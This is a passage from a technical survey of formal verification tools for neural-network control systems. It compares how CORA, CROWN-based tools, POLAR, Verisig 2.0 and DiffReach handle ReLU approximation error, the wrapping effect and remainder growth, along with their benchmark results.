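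$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 + 2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + 2\alpha_1^3\alpha_2 + \beta_1 \\ 4 + 2\alpha_2 + 2\alpha_1^3\alpha_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The terms in $\alpha$ correspond to the polynomial of a Taylor model, and the terms in $\beta$ to its remainder. A Taylor model's remainder is always a box, but here it is a zonotope, so one error variable can appear in several coordinates and cancel later.

CORA processes the network one neuron at a time. It computes the neuron's input as a polynomial zonotope, bounds its range $[a, b]$, chooses a quadratic approximation of the activation on that range, substitutes the input into it, and adds the approximation error. When a ReLU neuron is stable, it uses $0$ or $z$ exactly. When the neuron is unstable, CORA can fit the quadratic by least squares to ten sample points or use the formula

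$$g(z) = \frac{b\,(z-a)^2}{(b-a)^2},$$

which is the quadratic with value $0$ and slope $0$ at $a$ and value $b$ at $b$. If the negative part of the range is at least as long as the positive part, this is exactly the order-2 Bernstein polynomial. Otherwise the two differ. The table compares their errors with that of the best line, after centring each error interval on zero.

| Range | Best line | Bernstein, order 2 | CORA's formula |
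|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1, 1]$ | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| $[-10, 1]$ | 0.455 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| $[-1, 2]$ | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.174 |
| $[-1, 10]$ | 0.455 | 0.413 | 1.054 |

CORA's formula can be more accurate than the Bernstein polynomial when the range is moderately asymmetric. But on $[-1, 10]$, its error is more than twice that of a straight line, because the curve stays flat near $a$ and is far below ReLU in the middle of the range. Kochdumper and colleagues warn that the formula is accurate only when the range is close to symmetric, and suggest running several approximations in parallel and keeping the one with the smallest error.

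They compute the error for ReLU exactly. On each side of zero, the difference between ReLU and $g$ is a quadratic, whose extreme values can only be at the ends of the piece or where its slope is zero. The tool evaluates it at these few points, with no derivative of ReLU and no Lipschitz constant. It shifts the polynomial by the midpoint of the error interval and adds half the width as a new independent generator. (In the straight-line version, the printed formulas for the upper and lower errors have their signs exchanged.)

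For ReLU, Kochdumper and colleagues found that the formula usually enclosed the network's output more tightly than least squares did. On a single neuron with range $[-1, 1]$, however, least squares is more accurate. Its quadratic, fitted to ten samples, has an error of about $0.073$, while the formula's error is $0.125$. The formula probably does better on whole networks because of an effect that Huang and colleagues described for Taylor models. The least-squares quadratic has a coefficient of $0.43$ for $z^2$, compared with $0.25$ for the formula, so it magnifies the errors already in the neuron's input.

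This representation loses information when an input with error variables is squared, because the square contains products such as $\alpha_1\beta_1$ and $\beta_1\beta_2$, which the format does not allow. CORA replaces each product with a new independent factor, which removes the product's dependence on $\beta_1$. The number of generators also rises quickly. With 10 dependent and 20 independent generators, one quadratic neuron produces 430 independent ones. CORA therefore merges generators after each layer. In deep networks it can also use the straight line, which creates no products and adds only one error variable for each unstable neuron.

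When CORA combines the control input $u$ with the state $x$, both still use the same factors $\alpha_k$, so the plant calculation can cancel terms between them. These factors need not be the initial state variables, so the result is not an enclosure of the flowmap, and Wang and colleagues therefore class CORA as a range tool. The distinction matters for finding which initial state leads to which final state, but cancelling $u$ against $x$ requires only that they share variables.

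Kochdumper and colleagues proved the required properties for all five of their benchmarks with ReLU controllers, each in 13 seconds or less. These include TORA and the unicycle, the two that JuliaReach could prove only after splitting. Among the benchmarks with smooth activations, CORA failed only on the tanh controller that Verisig 2.0 had also failed to verify, and that POLAR did verify. Kochdumper and colleagues also tested the method on networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. They used quadratics in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest, and with recursive splitting they verified each of the five reported cases in under half a second.

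According to Sasaki and colleagues, the version of CORA in the 2026 competition can now automatically refine its neuron approximations when an enclosure is too loose. It also runs random simulations to look for violations before it attempts a proof. It confirms any violation it finds this way with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulations contain rounding and integration errors.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over a whole interval rather than around its midpoint. For $1/(1+25x^2)$ on $[-1, 1]$ at degree 10, the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the true range, while the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide. The method is meant for smooth functions. Its error shrinks geometrically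 with the degree, but more slowly the closer the function's singularities in the complex plane are to the real interval. ReLU's kink lies on the real line, so the error no longer shrinks geometrically and, by Bernstein's limit, can shrink no faster than about $0.14/n$ at degree $n$. Chebyshev polynomials still help at low degree, since the degree-2 series for ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ has an error of about $0.074$.

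### Linear bounds and Flow\*

CROWN is a method for verifying networks in isolation. It encloses the network between two linear functions of its input,

$$\underline{W}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; \kappa(x) \;\le\; \overline{W}x + \overline{b},$$

and finds them by working backwards from the output. The output is a weighted sum of neurons in the last hidden layer. To get the upper bound, CORA's quadratics give way to lines: CROWN replaces each neuron with a positive weight by a line above its activation and each neuron with a negative weight by a line below it. This gives a weighted sum of neurons in the layer before, and CROWN repeats the replacement until only the inputs remain. For an unstable ReLU neuron, the line above runs from $(a, 0)$ to $(b, b)$, and the line below can be $\alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

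Working backwards preserves cancellations. In the earlier example, the neurons $0.5h + 1$ and $0.4h + 1$ combine into $0.1h$ before CROWN replaces $h$, so the error of $h$ enters only once. The verifier α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes $\alpha$ with gradient descent and splitting unstable neurons into their two cases.

Wang and colleagues combined α,β-CROWN with Flow\* as a baseline for POLAR-Express. At each control step, α,β-CROWN computes lower and upper bounds for each control input, and Flow\* treats the input as an unknown constant in that interval. The combination keeps only the extreme values of α,β-CROWN's linear functions, which explains the wide flowpipes mentioned at the start.

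CROWN-Reach, a newer tool from the developers of α,β-CROWN, keeps the linear functions. Sasaki and colleagues, who include its developers, write that it combines these functions symbolically with Flow\*'s Taylor models. It also splits the initial set where the enclosure is too loose. It computes the network's bounds on a graphics processor and the Taylor models on ordinary processor cores. The developers had not yet published the algorithm in detail at the time of the 2026 competition.

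If the plant is discrete-time, linear bounds can cover the whole loop. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to treat the plant and controller as a single formula and bound the next state directly. In the example with $x - u$, the state then cancels. However, the result is a box of next states, so repeating the calculation from it loses the relationships between state variables.

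All these methods for sampled controllers need to bound the network only over the states at the sampling time. A controller that reacts continuously is harder, because the bound has to hold for every state the plant passes through, and the tool does not know those states until it has used the bound. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, begin with a guess:

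1. They simulate the system from random states in a small cell and draw an enlarged box around the start and end points.
2. They fit a linear function to the controller on this box and add an interval that covers its error.
3. They compute the reachable set with CORA and check that it stays inside the box.
4. If it does not, they enlarge the box and start again.

They applied this to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. The system has two state variables and a seven-layer ReLU network that includes a model of the camera images.

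### Taylor models of fixed size

A pair of linear bounds with the same slope is a Taylor model of order 1. If $\underline{W} = \overline{W} = A$, the network's output lies in $Ax$ plus the interval from $\underline{b}$ to $\overline{b}$. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou connect CROWN to Taylor-model flowpipes in their tool DiffReach by requiring CROWN to use the same slope for both bounds.

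Bounds with different slopes would need a further conversion, which can enlarge the remainder. For one ReLU neuron on $[-1, 1]$, CROWN might use the lower line $0$ and the upper line $\tfrac12 z + \tfrac12$. Their average, $\tfrac14 z + \tfrac14$, needs a remainder of $\pm\tfrac12$, because the lines are $1$ apart at $z = 1$. With a common slope of $\tfrac12$, the remainder is $\pm\tfrac14$, as in the zonotope relaxation.

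DiffReach runs entirely on a graphics processor. Such hardware works best on arrays whose size never changes, whereas the number of terms in an ordinary Taylor model varies during the calculation. Shen and Chou therefore allow only two forms,

$$c + Az + I \qquad \text{or} \qquad c + Az + B\,\tau z + I,$$

where $z$ contains the $n$ state variables and time, $\tau$ is the time since the start of the integration step, and $A$ and $B$ are matrices. The term $B\,\tau z$ lets the influence of each state variable change during the step. Products of two state variables go into the remainder. For a system with 72 state variables, the larger form has about 10,600 coefficients, while a full quadratic would have about 200,000.

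At each control step, the state has the form $c + Az + r$ with $r$ in the remainder interval $I$. DiffReach first moves any $\tau z$ terms into $I$. It then treats $z$ and $r$ as separate inputs to the network and uses CROWN to bound the output by a linear function of both. It replaces $r$ by its interval only after this, so errors from earlier steps can cancel inside the network, which they cannot do when a plain Taylor model is passed through layer by layer. The output is a Taylor model in the same variables $z$ as the state, so the plant calculation keeps the dependence between the output and the state.

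Shen and Chou contrast this with POLAR and CROWN-Reach, which they say typically pass only intervals between network and plant. That is wrong for POLAR, which passes Taylor models, and it conflicts with the CROWN-Reach developers' account. DiffReach is more clearly new in that its entire calculation runs in parallel and is differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so engineers can penalise large reachable sets during training.

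The paper gives no formula for any activation function and does not name the activations in its test networks, so its experiments are not direct evidence about ReLU controllers. ReLU poses no difficulty in principle, though, because CROWN needs only a line above and a line below each activation. If the two lines also share a slope at each neuron, the narrowest enclosure of an unstable ReLU is the zonotope relaxation.

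DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as the standard CROWN calculation over ten steps for a discrete-time network with three layers of 96 neurons. Its enclosures were slightly looser, because CROWN analysed all the steps together. Immrax was a little faster than DiffReach on a quadrotor in continuous time, but its intervals were much wider, and up to 95 per cent of its enclosures grew to infinite size. Shen and Chou did not compare DiffReach with POLAR-Express, CORA or CROWN-Reach.

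They also analysed a swarm of six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables. One hundred steps of 0.02 seconds took 0.2 seconds to compute. In the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as large as the region covered by 100,000 simulations. Simulations miss some reachable states, so the true overestimation is smaller.

A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The enclosure of its tip measured $0.84$ by $1.23$, compared with $0.48$ by $0.63$ for the simulations. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the enclosure to $0.74$ by $0.90$ and still took less than 0.4 seconds.

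Speed makes splitting practical, but errors still build up over time. For a quadrotor with a neural controller in continuous time, the median enclosure had 1.9 times the volume of the simulated region over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude the 42 per cent of runs in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting into eight pieces reduced the ratio over the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24 per cent.

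## Keeping the remainder small over layers and control steps

A better approximation of each activation reduces the error that a neuron adds, but existing errors still grow as they pass through the network. This second weakness of Taylor models affects both smooth and ReLU controllers. Each layer multiplies the incoming remainder by its weights and adds the approximation errors of its own neurons. With 20 inputs and weights of $0.5$ or $-0.5$, the remainder grows tenfold in each weighted sum. A sigmoid then shrinks it, but a ReLU neuron whose input is always positive passes it on in full, so three such ReLU layers multiply it by 1,000.

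The remainder of the control input then enters the plant, and the state carries it back into the network at the next control step. If each step enlarges the remainder by 10 per cent, 50 steps enlarge it by a factor of 117. At 30 per cent per step, the factor is about 500,000. Some of this growth can be real, since a controller may amplify small differences between states, but much of it comes only from storing the remainder as a box.

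### The wrapping effect

Rotating the square $[-1, 1]^2$ by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it has sides $\sqrt2$ times as long as the square's. Rotating this box by another 45 degrees and enclosing it again gives a box with sides twice as long as the original square's. Together, the two rotations make a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself, so a tool that combined them before drawing a box would get the original square back.

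This growth is the wrapping effect, which *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) traces to Moore's work in 1965. Every box contains points that the system cannot reach, and the next box must also enclose the solutions that start from those points. Moore's standard example is the plant $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$, $\dot{x}_2 = -x_1$, whose solutions circle around the origin. Drawing a new box every 45 degrees makes the sides 16 times as long after one full circle. Shorter steps increase this factor, which approaches $e^{2\pi}$, or about 535, as the step length approaches zero.

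Layers of a network can have the same effect. Consider two layers that both have the weight matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with biases large enough to keep every ReLU neuron active. A remainder of $\pm 0.01$ in each input becomes $\pm 0.02$ after the first layer and $\pm 0.04$ after the second. The product $W^2$ is twice the identity matrix, however, so the true error is at most $\pm 0.02$. As Wang and colleagues point out, Taylor models are not immune to wrapping, because tools compute their remainders with interval arithmetic.

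The feedback loop loses information in a similar way. Suppose the state is $x = p + e$ with $e$ in $\pm 0.01$, the controller computes $u = 0.5x$, and the next state is $x - u$. Each step halves the error, but the tool gives $u$ a separate remainder of $\pm 0.005$, so the subtraction produces $0.5p \pm 0.015$. After ten steps the remainder is about $\pm 0.58$, although the true error has shrunk to $\pm 0.00001$.

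### Preconditioning in Verisig 2.0

Verisig 2.0 uses two remedies that Makino and Berz developed for differential equations. One is preconditioning, which describes a set in coordinates that suit its shape. *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) reviews several types, which differ in how they choose the coordinates. Ivanov and colleagues use the QR type and apply it to each layer of the network as follows.

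1. With all variables scaled to $[-1, 1]$, write the layer's weighted sums as $c + Mx + N(x) + I$, where $c$ holds the constants, $Mx$ the linear terms, $N(x)$ the higher-order terms and $I$ the remainder.
2. Factor the matrix $M$ into $QR$. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $Q$ only rotates or reflects. $R$ has zeros below its diagonal.
3. Introduce new variables $w = Rx + Q^{\top}(c + N(x) + I)$. The weighted sums are then simply $Qw$.
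4. Compute the activations' Taylor models for the input $Qw$, which has no remainder.
5. Substitute the Taylor model of $w$ to return to the variables $x$.

(In the last line of the printed algorithm, $I$ stands where $Q^{\top}I$ should be.)

The purpose is to avoid loose interval bounds on the polynomials, since the product rule multiplies these bounds by the remainder. Suppose that two weighted sums have the linear part

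$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As $x$ ranges over $[-1, 1]^2$, the points $Mx$ fill a thin parallelogram of area $0.4$. The smallest upright box around it has area $15.2$. Here $Q$ turns the axes by 45 degrees, and the smallest box in the turned coordinates has area $0.78$.

QR preconditioning works for any matrix $M$, even one without an inverse. It helps most when the linear terms dominate, because they alone determine the rotation. Ivanov and colleagues therefore scale the variables to $[-1, 1]$, so that their powers never exceed 1 in size. The tool must also widen the remainder slightly to cover rounding errors in $Q$. Ivanov and colleagues repeat the whole procedure at every layer, because a rotation chosen for one layer helps little at the next.

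### Shrink wrapping

Preconditioning slows the growth of the remainder but cannot stop it. Once the remainder makes up a large part of the enclosure, Taylor model arithmetic is hardly better than interval arithmetic. Shrink wrapping then replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder.

*Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gives a small example of why a larger set can lead to a tighter result. Let $y = x \pm 0.1$ with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. Squaring this Taylor model gives $x^2 \pm 0.21$, whose range is $[-0.21, 1.21]$, although a square cannot be negative. The model $y = 1.1x'$ with $x'$ in $[-1, 1]$ covers the same values of $y$ without a remainder, and its square, $1.21x'^2$, has the exact range $[0, 1.21]$. In the feedback example, the state and the control input would share $x'$, so the subtraction would cancel correctly.

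After wrapping, a state that belonged to $x = 0.5$ may belong to a different value of the new variable $x'$. The new model therefore encloses the set of states but no longer shows which initial state leads to which of them. The tool has to wrap all state variables together, because if it wrapped only some, the polynomials would combine values that belong to different states.

In Makino and Berz's version, the tool first shifts the polynomial and multiplies it by the inverse of its linear part, so that it becomes $f(x) = x + g(x)$ with a small $g$. It then enlarges the result by a factor $q$ just above 1 and drops the remainder. Makino and Berz multiply $f$ itself by $q$, and Bünger shows that this can leave out points that belong to the set. One of his counterexamples is

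$$f(x_1, x_2) = \big(x_1,\; x_2 + 0.1(x_1^2 - x_2^2)\big)$$

with a remainder of $\pm 0.005$. The point $(0.995, 1.005)$ belongs to the original enclosure, but it lies just outside the new one. An enclosure with such a gap proves nothing.

Bünger repairs the method by stretching the domain instead, so that the new model is $f(qx)$. In the simplest form of his theorem, the remainder is $\pm r$ in each of $n$ coordinates, and every partial derivative of $g$ is at most $t$ in size, with $t < 1/n$. The factor

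$$q = 1 + \frac{r}{1 - nt}$$

is then large enough. For $n = 2$, $t = 0.1$ and $r = 0.01$, it is $1.0125$. The bound on the derivatives has to hold on the stretched domain, and the linear part needs an inverse. Bünger adds that the evidence for the benefits of shrink wrapping is numerical, and that a complete error analysis is still missing.

The flaw does not affect Verisig 2.0, which uses a cruder version. It computes an interval $[a_i, b_i]$ for each state variable and replaces that variable's Taylor model by

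$$\frac{a_i + b_i}{2} + \frac{b_i - a_i}{2}\,x_i', \qquad x_i' \in [-1, 1].$$

This needs neither an inverse nor a bound on derivatives. Ivanov and colleagues report that in their initial experiments it was at least as precise as the derivative-based method. But it turns the set of states into a box, which discards every relationship between the state variables. For the thin parallelogram above, the box has 38 times the original area. Verisig 2.0 therefore wraps only when the remainder exceeds both $10^{-6}$ and 1 per cent of the Taylor model's total range.

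Ivanov and colleagues say that preconditioning is particularly useful on the cruise-control benchmark because of its larger input space. But they compare Verisig 2.0 only with versions and tools that lack both techniques, so their results do not show how much each one contributes.

Le and colleagues, continuing the work on Verisig, write that the error from shrink wrapping increases dramatically in systems with many state variables. Their controllers run gradient descent instead of a neural network, and the intermediate results add many variables to the state. Le and colleagues wrap these variables separately from the plant's. Each one keeps its polynomial, and only its remainder becomes a new variable, much like an error variable in a zonotope. This loses nothing at first, but it makes the polynomials larger. At order 4, going from six variables to 14 raises the maximum number of coefficients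 from 210 to 3,060. The tool therefore moves all terms with the extra variables back into the remainder before it returns to analyzing the plant.

The method was tested on a quadcopter and on a cart that balances a pole, both from very small initial sets. The cart's enclosures diverged after it reversed direction unless the tool used both the new wrapping and a form of symbolic remainders. Analyzing five seconds of motion took more than five hours.

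### Symbolic remainders in POLAR

POLAR stores a remainder as a box together with the matrices that still have to act on it, and multiplies these matrices together before applying them to the box. This avoids enclosing the remainder in a new box after every layer. Huang and colleagues adapted the technique from a method for differential equations.

This works only for the linear part of a layer, so the tool has to separate that part from the rest. Write the polynomials that approximate the activations of layer $i$ as

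$$\Lambda_i z + h_i(z),$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_i$ contains each neuron's coefficient of $z$, and $h_i$ contains the constants and all terms of degree 2 or more. Let $E_i$ be the box of approximation errors. The first layer receives $p_1(x_0) + e_1$, with $e_1$ somewhere in the box $I_1$, and computes the weighted sums $z_1 = W_1(p_1 + e_1) + b_1$. Its output lies in

$$\Lambda_1 W_1 p_1 + \Lambda_1 b_1 + h_1(z_1) + E_1 + \Lambda_1 W_1 e_1.$$

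The tool evaluates every term except the last with ordinary Taylor model arithmetic, which gives $q_1 + J_1$. The incoming error still affects $J_1$ through the nonlinear part $h_1$. For the last term, the tool stores only the matrix $A_1 = \Lambda_1 W_1$ and the box $I_1$.

The second layer treats $q_1 + J_1 + A_1 I_1$ in the same way. With $A_2 = \Lambda_2 W_2$, its output lies in

$$q_2 + J_2 + A_2 J_1 + A_2 A_1 I_1.$$

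The errors of the first layer, $J_1$, now have a matrix of their own. After $m$ layers the remainder is

$$J_m + A_m J_{m-1} + A_m A_{m-1} J_{m-2} + \dots + A_m \cdots A_1 I_1,$$

and the tool converts this sum to a box only at the end. In the example with the two layers $W$, the product $A_2 A_1$ is twice the identity, and the result is the correct $\pm 0.02$.

This requires extra matrix multiplication, because at layer $i$ the tool multiplies $A_i$ into each of the $i - 1$ products it has stored so far. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, while the plain method's grows linearly. A network with three hidden layers and an output layer needs six extra matrix products per control step, none larger than the widest layer requires.

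POLAR keeps remainders symbolic only within the network. It passes the control input to the plant with an ordinary interval as its remainder, so it does not improve on the $\pm 0.015$ for $x - u$ in the feedback example.

### What a ReLU neuron passes on

For ReLU, the entries of $\Lambda_i$ depend on each neuron's range. A neuron that is always positive has coefficient 1 and adds no error, so the stored remainder passes through unchanged. A neuron that is always negative has coefficient 0, which removes its part of the remainder. If every neuron is stable in one of these two ways, $h_i$ and $E_i$ are zero, and the tool carries the remainder through the network without wrapping.

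For an unstable neuron, the coefficient is the slope of the Bernstein polynomial at zero, which always lies between 0 and 1. The table gives examples for order 2.

| Range of $z$ | Coefficient of $z$ | New error |
|---|---|---|
| always positive | 1 | 0 |
| $[-0.1, 1]$ | 0.83 | $\pm 0.041$ |
| $[-1, 1]$ | 0.5 | $\pm 0.125$ |
| $[-1, 0.1]$ | 0.17 | $\pm 0.041$ |
| always negative | 0 | 0 |

The new error goes into $J_i$, and from the next layer on the tool carries it symbolically as well.

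An unstable neuron passes on only part of its incoming error in this form. On $[-r, r]$ the order-2 polynomial has the quadratic term $z^2/(4r)$. An input error of size $e$ can change that term by about $e/2$, and the linear term passes on another $e/2$. At the edge of the range, the tool therefore carries only half the error symbolically and evaluates the other half as an interval. At order 1 there is no quadratic term, so the whole error stays symbolic, but the neuron's own error is twice as large.

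### POLAR's test on a quadrotor

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of symbolic remainders in the same quadrotor runs that showed how often POLAR selects Bernstein polynomials. The initial set has the same radius in all three positions and velocities, and the angles and their rates start at zero. The table shows the width of the altitude's remainder after 50 control steps, in thousandths. A dash means the analysis did not finish.

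| Radius | Order | Taylor models only | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 2 | – | 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | – | – | 37 |

At radius 0.1 and order 3, symbolic remainders cut the remainder's width from $0.0018$ to $0.00022$, a factor of eight. Raising the order from 3 to 4 instead cuts it only to $0.0016$, so most of the remainder at this radius does not come from truncated terms. At radius 0.2, symbolic remainders reduce the width by a smaller factor, about five. With larger sets, more of the error probably passes through the nonlinear terms, which symbolic remainders do not cover.

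The extra matrix products took very little time in this test. At radius 0.05 and order 2, the time rose from 229 to 233 seconds. At radius 0.2 and order 4, it fell from 761 to 403 seconds, because tighter enclosures make the later flowpipes easier to compute.

The only run that finished at radius 0.4 took 1,271 seconds. Its remainder was $0.037$ wide, almost a third of the width of the target altitude range, $0.94$ to $1.06$. In a separate test at radius 0.05, POLAR proved that the quadrotor reaches the target for controllers with two to five layers of up to 200 neurons. Huang and colleagues found that the initial radius affected the running time far more than network size did.

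The controllers in these tests use sigmoid activations, so the ablation does not measure how well the Bernstein rule works for ReLU. POLAR used Taylor polynomials for most of these neurons, which it cannot do for an unstable ReLU. The benefit of symbolic remainders could also differ for ReLU, because it depends on how many neurons are stable. The paper has no ablation for a ReLU controller.

### How a remainder reaches $10^{15}$

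Huang and colleagues ran Verisig 2.0 on the same quadrotor at radius 0.4. The first three control steps took more than five hours, and at the fourth the remainder of the network's output reached $10^{15}$. In the later POLAR-Express paper, Wang and colleagues report that Verisig 2.0 failed during the first step, after 17,939 seconds. They do not explain the difference. Both tests come from the developers of a competing tool, and Verisig 2.0's own quadrotor benchmark has six state variables and an initial set only $0.025$ wide. The failure is still consistent with Le and colleagues' later warning about shrink wrapping in high dimensions.

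Derivative-based error bounds can become very large within a few layers. If a sigmoid neuron's input ranges over $[-100, 100]$, the error bound for its second-order Taylor polynomial is about 20,000. With a weight of 1, the bound for a neuron in the next layer is then about $2 \times 10^{11}$, and after one more layer it is far beyond $10^{15}$. A sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, so even using $[0, 1]$ as the enclosure would be better.

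A Bernstein polynomial of the sigmoid also stays between 0 and 1, so its error is less than 1 on any range, apart from the allowance for the gaps between samples. This may be why a small share of Bernstein polynomials was enough to keep some of POLAR's runs from failing. For ReLU, the error of the order-2 Bernstein rule is $12.5$ on $[-100, 100]$ and grows only in proportion to the range. Each layer of a ReLU network can still multiply the remainder, but it cannot cube it.

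## What the tool comparisons show

Two sets of results show how well these methods work on ReLU controllers. For the POLAR-Express paper, the tool's developers ran it and six other tools. In the yearly ARCH-COMP competition, each team runs its own tool on shared benchmarks.

### POLAR-Express and six other tools

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with Verisig 2.0, RINO, NNV, JuliaReach, CORA and the combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow\*. They used a six-core 2.2 GHz computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, plus a graphics card for α,β-CROWN. They tuned every tool for every benchmark, tried to get enclosures of similar size from all of them, and compared running times. A run ended when the tool reached a verdict, reported an error or had a system failure such as running out of memory. If the enclosure was too large for a verdict even with the best settings they could find, they recorded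 the result as unknown.

Benchmarks 1 to 6 are the six systems from the ReachNN tests, each again tested with a ReLU, a sigmoid, a tanh and a mixed controller. The mixed controllers use ReLU in the hidden layers and a smooth activation in the output layer. Each system must reach a target set in 10 to 60 control steps. The table shows the results for the pure ReLU controllers. It omits Verisig 2.0 and RINO, which require differentiable activations. Each number is the time in seconds a tool took to prove the property.

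| Benchmark | Inputs | Hidden layers | POLAR-Express | CORA | JuliaReach | NNV | α,β-CROWN + Flow\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 0.17 | 6.7 | 19.7 | error | unknown |
| 2 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 0.03 | 4.0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 3 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 1.15 | 4.5 | 17.6 | unknown | unknown |
| 4 | 3 | 2 × 20 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 16.6 | error | unknown |
| 5 | 3 | 3 × 100 | 1.82 | 3.4 | unknown | error | unknown |
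| 6 | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.10 | 8.6 | 19.6 | unknown | unknown |

POLAR-Express and CORA proved all six properties. JuliaReach failed on benchmarks 2 and 5, where its enclosures were too large. For the mixed controllers, POLAR-Express and CORA proved five properties and disproved the one on benchmark 3. JuliaReach reached the same results on four benchmarks and again failed on 2 and 5.

The POLAR-Express times are for a single thread. Using twelve threads made the tool slower on every ReLU controller in the table, because managing the threads took more time than they saved. POLAR-Express was more than 100 times as fast as CORA on benchmark 2, but less than twice as fast on benchmark 5, which has by far the largest network. Much of CORA's time on the small networks may therefore be fixed overhead.

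POLAR-Express also processed each ReLU network faster than the sigmoid and tanh networks for the same benchmark. On benchmark 1, the ReLU network took 0.09 seconds, the sigmoid network 1.0 and the tanh network 2.6. Part of the difference comes from the method, which constructs two approximations for each smooth neuron and at most one for each ReLU neuron. But the networks also have different weights and may steer the system through different states, so the times don't show that a ReLU controller is easier to verify than a smooth controller that does the same job.

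Some of these tasks may barely test how a tool treats unstable neurons. In the ReachNN tests, the ReLU controller for benchmark 2 appeared to be linear on the initial box. If Wang and colleagues used the same network, the rule for unstable neurons made no difference at the first control step. The published times do not separate the time spent on stable neurons from the time spent on unstable ones.

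### One task, run by different teams

Since Wang and colleagues developed POLAR-Express, they probably knew its settings better than those of the other tools. The competition provides a partial check, because its TORA benchmark has the same initial and target sets as benchmark 6. One of its TORA controllers also appears to be the mixed controller from their comparison. (The competition's description of the benchmark gives this controller sigmoid hidden layers, but the teams behind CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach call it a ReLU/tanh controller.)

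The next table compares the two results for this controller. The competition results are from 2026, as reported by Sasaki and colleagues, except for NNV's, which is from *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024).

| Tool | Run by Wang and colleagues | Run by its own developers |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 0.10 s | 0.10 s (the same run) |
| JuliaReach | 19.6 s | 0.12 s |
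| CORA | 5.1 s | 2.4 s |
| NNV | unknown | 282 s |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow\* | unknown | 5.9 s (as CROWN-Reach) |

The difference for JuliaReach is probably due mostly to how Wang and colleagues measured the time. By default, JuliaReach runs each analysis twice and reports the time of the second run. Wang and colleagues reported the first run instead, because they suspected that the second reused saved computations. But Julia, the language the tool is written in, compiles a program the first time it runs, so their times probably include compilation. That would explain why JuliaReach took between 16 and 21 seconds on all six benchmarks, even though the networks and plants differ greatly. Wang and colleagues attribute the similar times to memory allocation.

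How the tool is used determines which run is the fairer measure. An engineer who wants a single proof has to wait for the compilation, but one who analyses hundreds of small initial sets waits for it only once. In the second case, POLAR-Express's nearly 200-fold lead on this task may disappear. The two times come from different machines and different versions of JuliaReach, so comparing them cannot establish which tool is faster.

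NNV's developers got their proof by dividing the initial set into 768 pieces. An "unknown" in Wang and colleagues' table therefore means that a tool failed with the settings they tried. Its developers might still have found a proof with other settings.

The last row is relevant to the choice between range and function enclosures because CROWN-Reach keeps the linear functions that Wang and colleagues' combination reduced to intervals. CROWN-Reach's developers mention no splitting for this controller, so the linear functions are the most likely reason it succeeded.

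Results from different papers are comparable only if the initial and target sets match. They match for benchmark 1. ReachNN took 589 seconds in 2019 to prove the property for the mixed controller, and POLAR-Express took 0.17 seconds. Different hardware cannot explain a gap that large.

### The complaint about CORA

Wang and colleagues also report that CORA gave unsound results on two systems. On the quadrotor with 12 state variables, its reachable sets did not contain the simulated runs. On benchmark 5, CORA's reachable sets and simulations both differed from those of the other tools.

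The two cases may have different causes. A simulation does not approximate neurons, so if CORA's simulations of benchmark 5 were also different, CORA may have been analysing a different system, for example because someone entered the plant's equations or the scaling of the network's output incorrectly. The quadrotor result is more serious because it points to an error in the enclosure itself. However, the quadrotor's controller uses sigmoid, so the result is not direct evidence against CORA's method for ReLU.

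The competition includes a quadrotor task with the same network size, initial set and target. CORA verified it in 215 seconds in 2024 and in 33 seconds in 2026. CROWN-Reach also verified it, using a different method, after splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces and computing for almost an hour. POLAR-Express proved the property too. The controller therefore very probably meets the benchmark's requirements, but the tools' agreement does not show that the version of CORA Wang and colleagues tested was sound.

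It is safest to disregard CORA's results for the ReLU controllers on benchmark 5. On the other five benchmarks, CORA and POLAR-Express agree about every ReLU and mixed controller.

### The yearly competition

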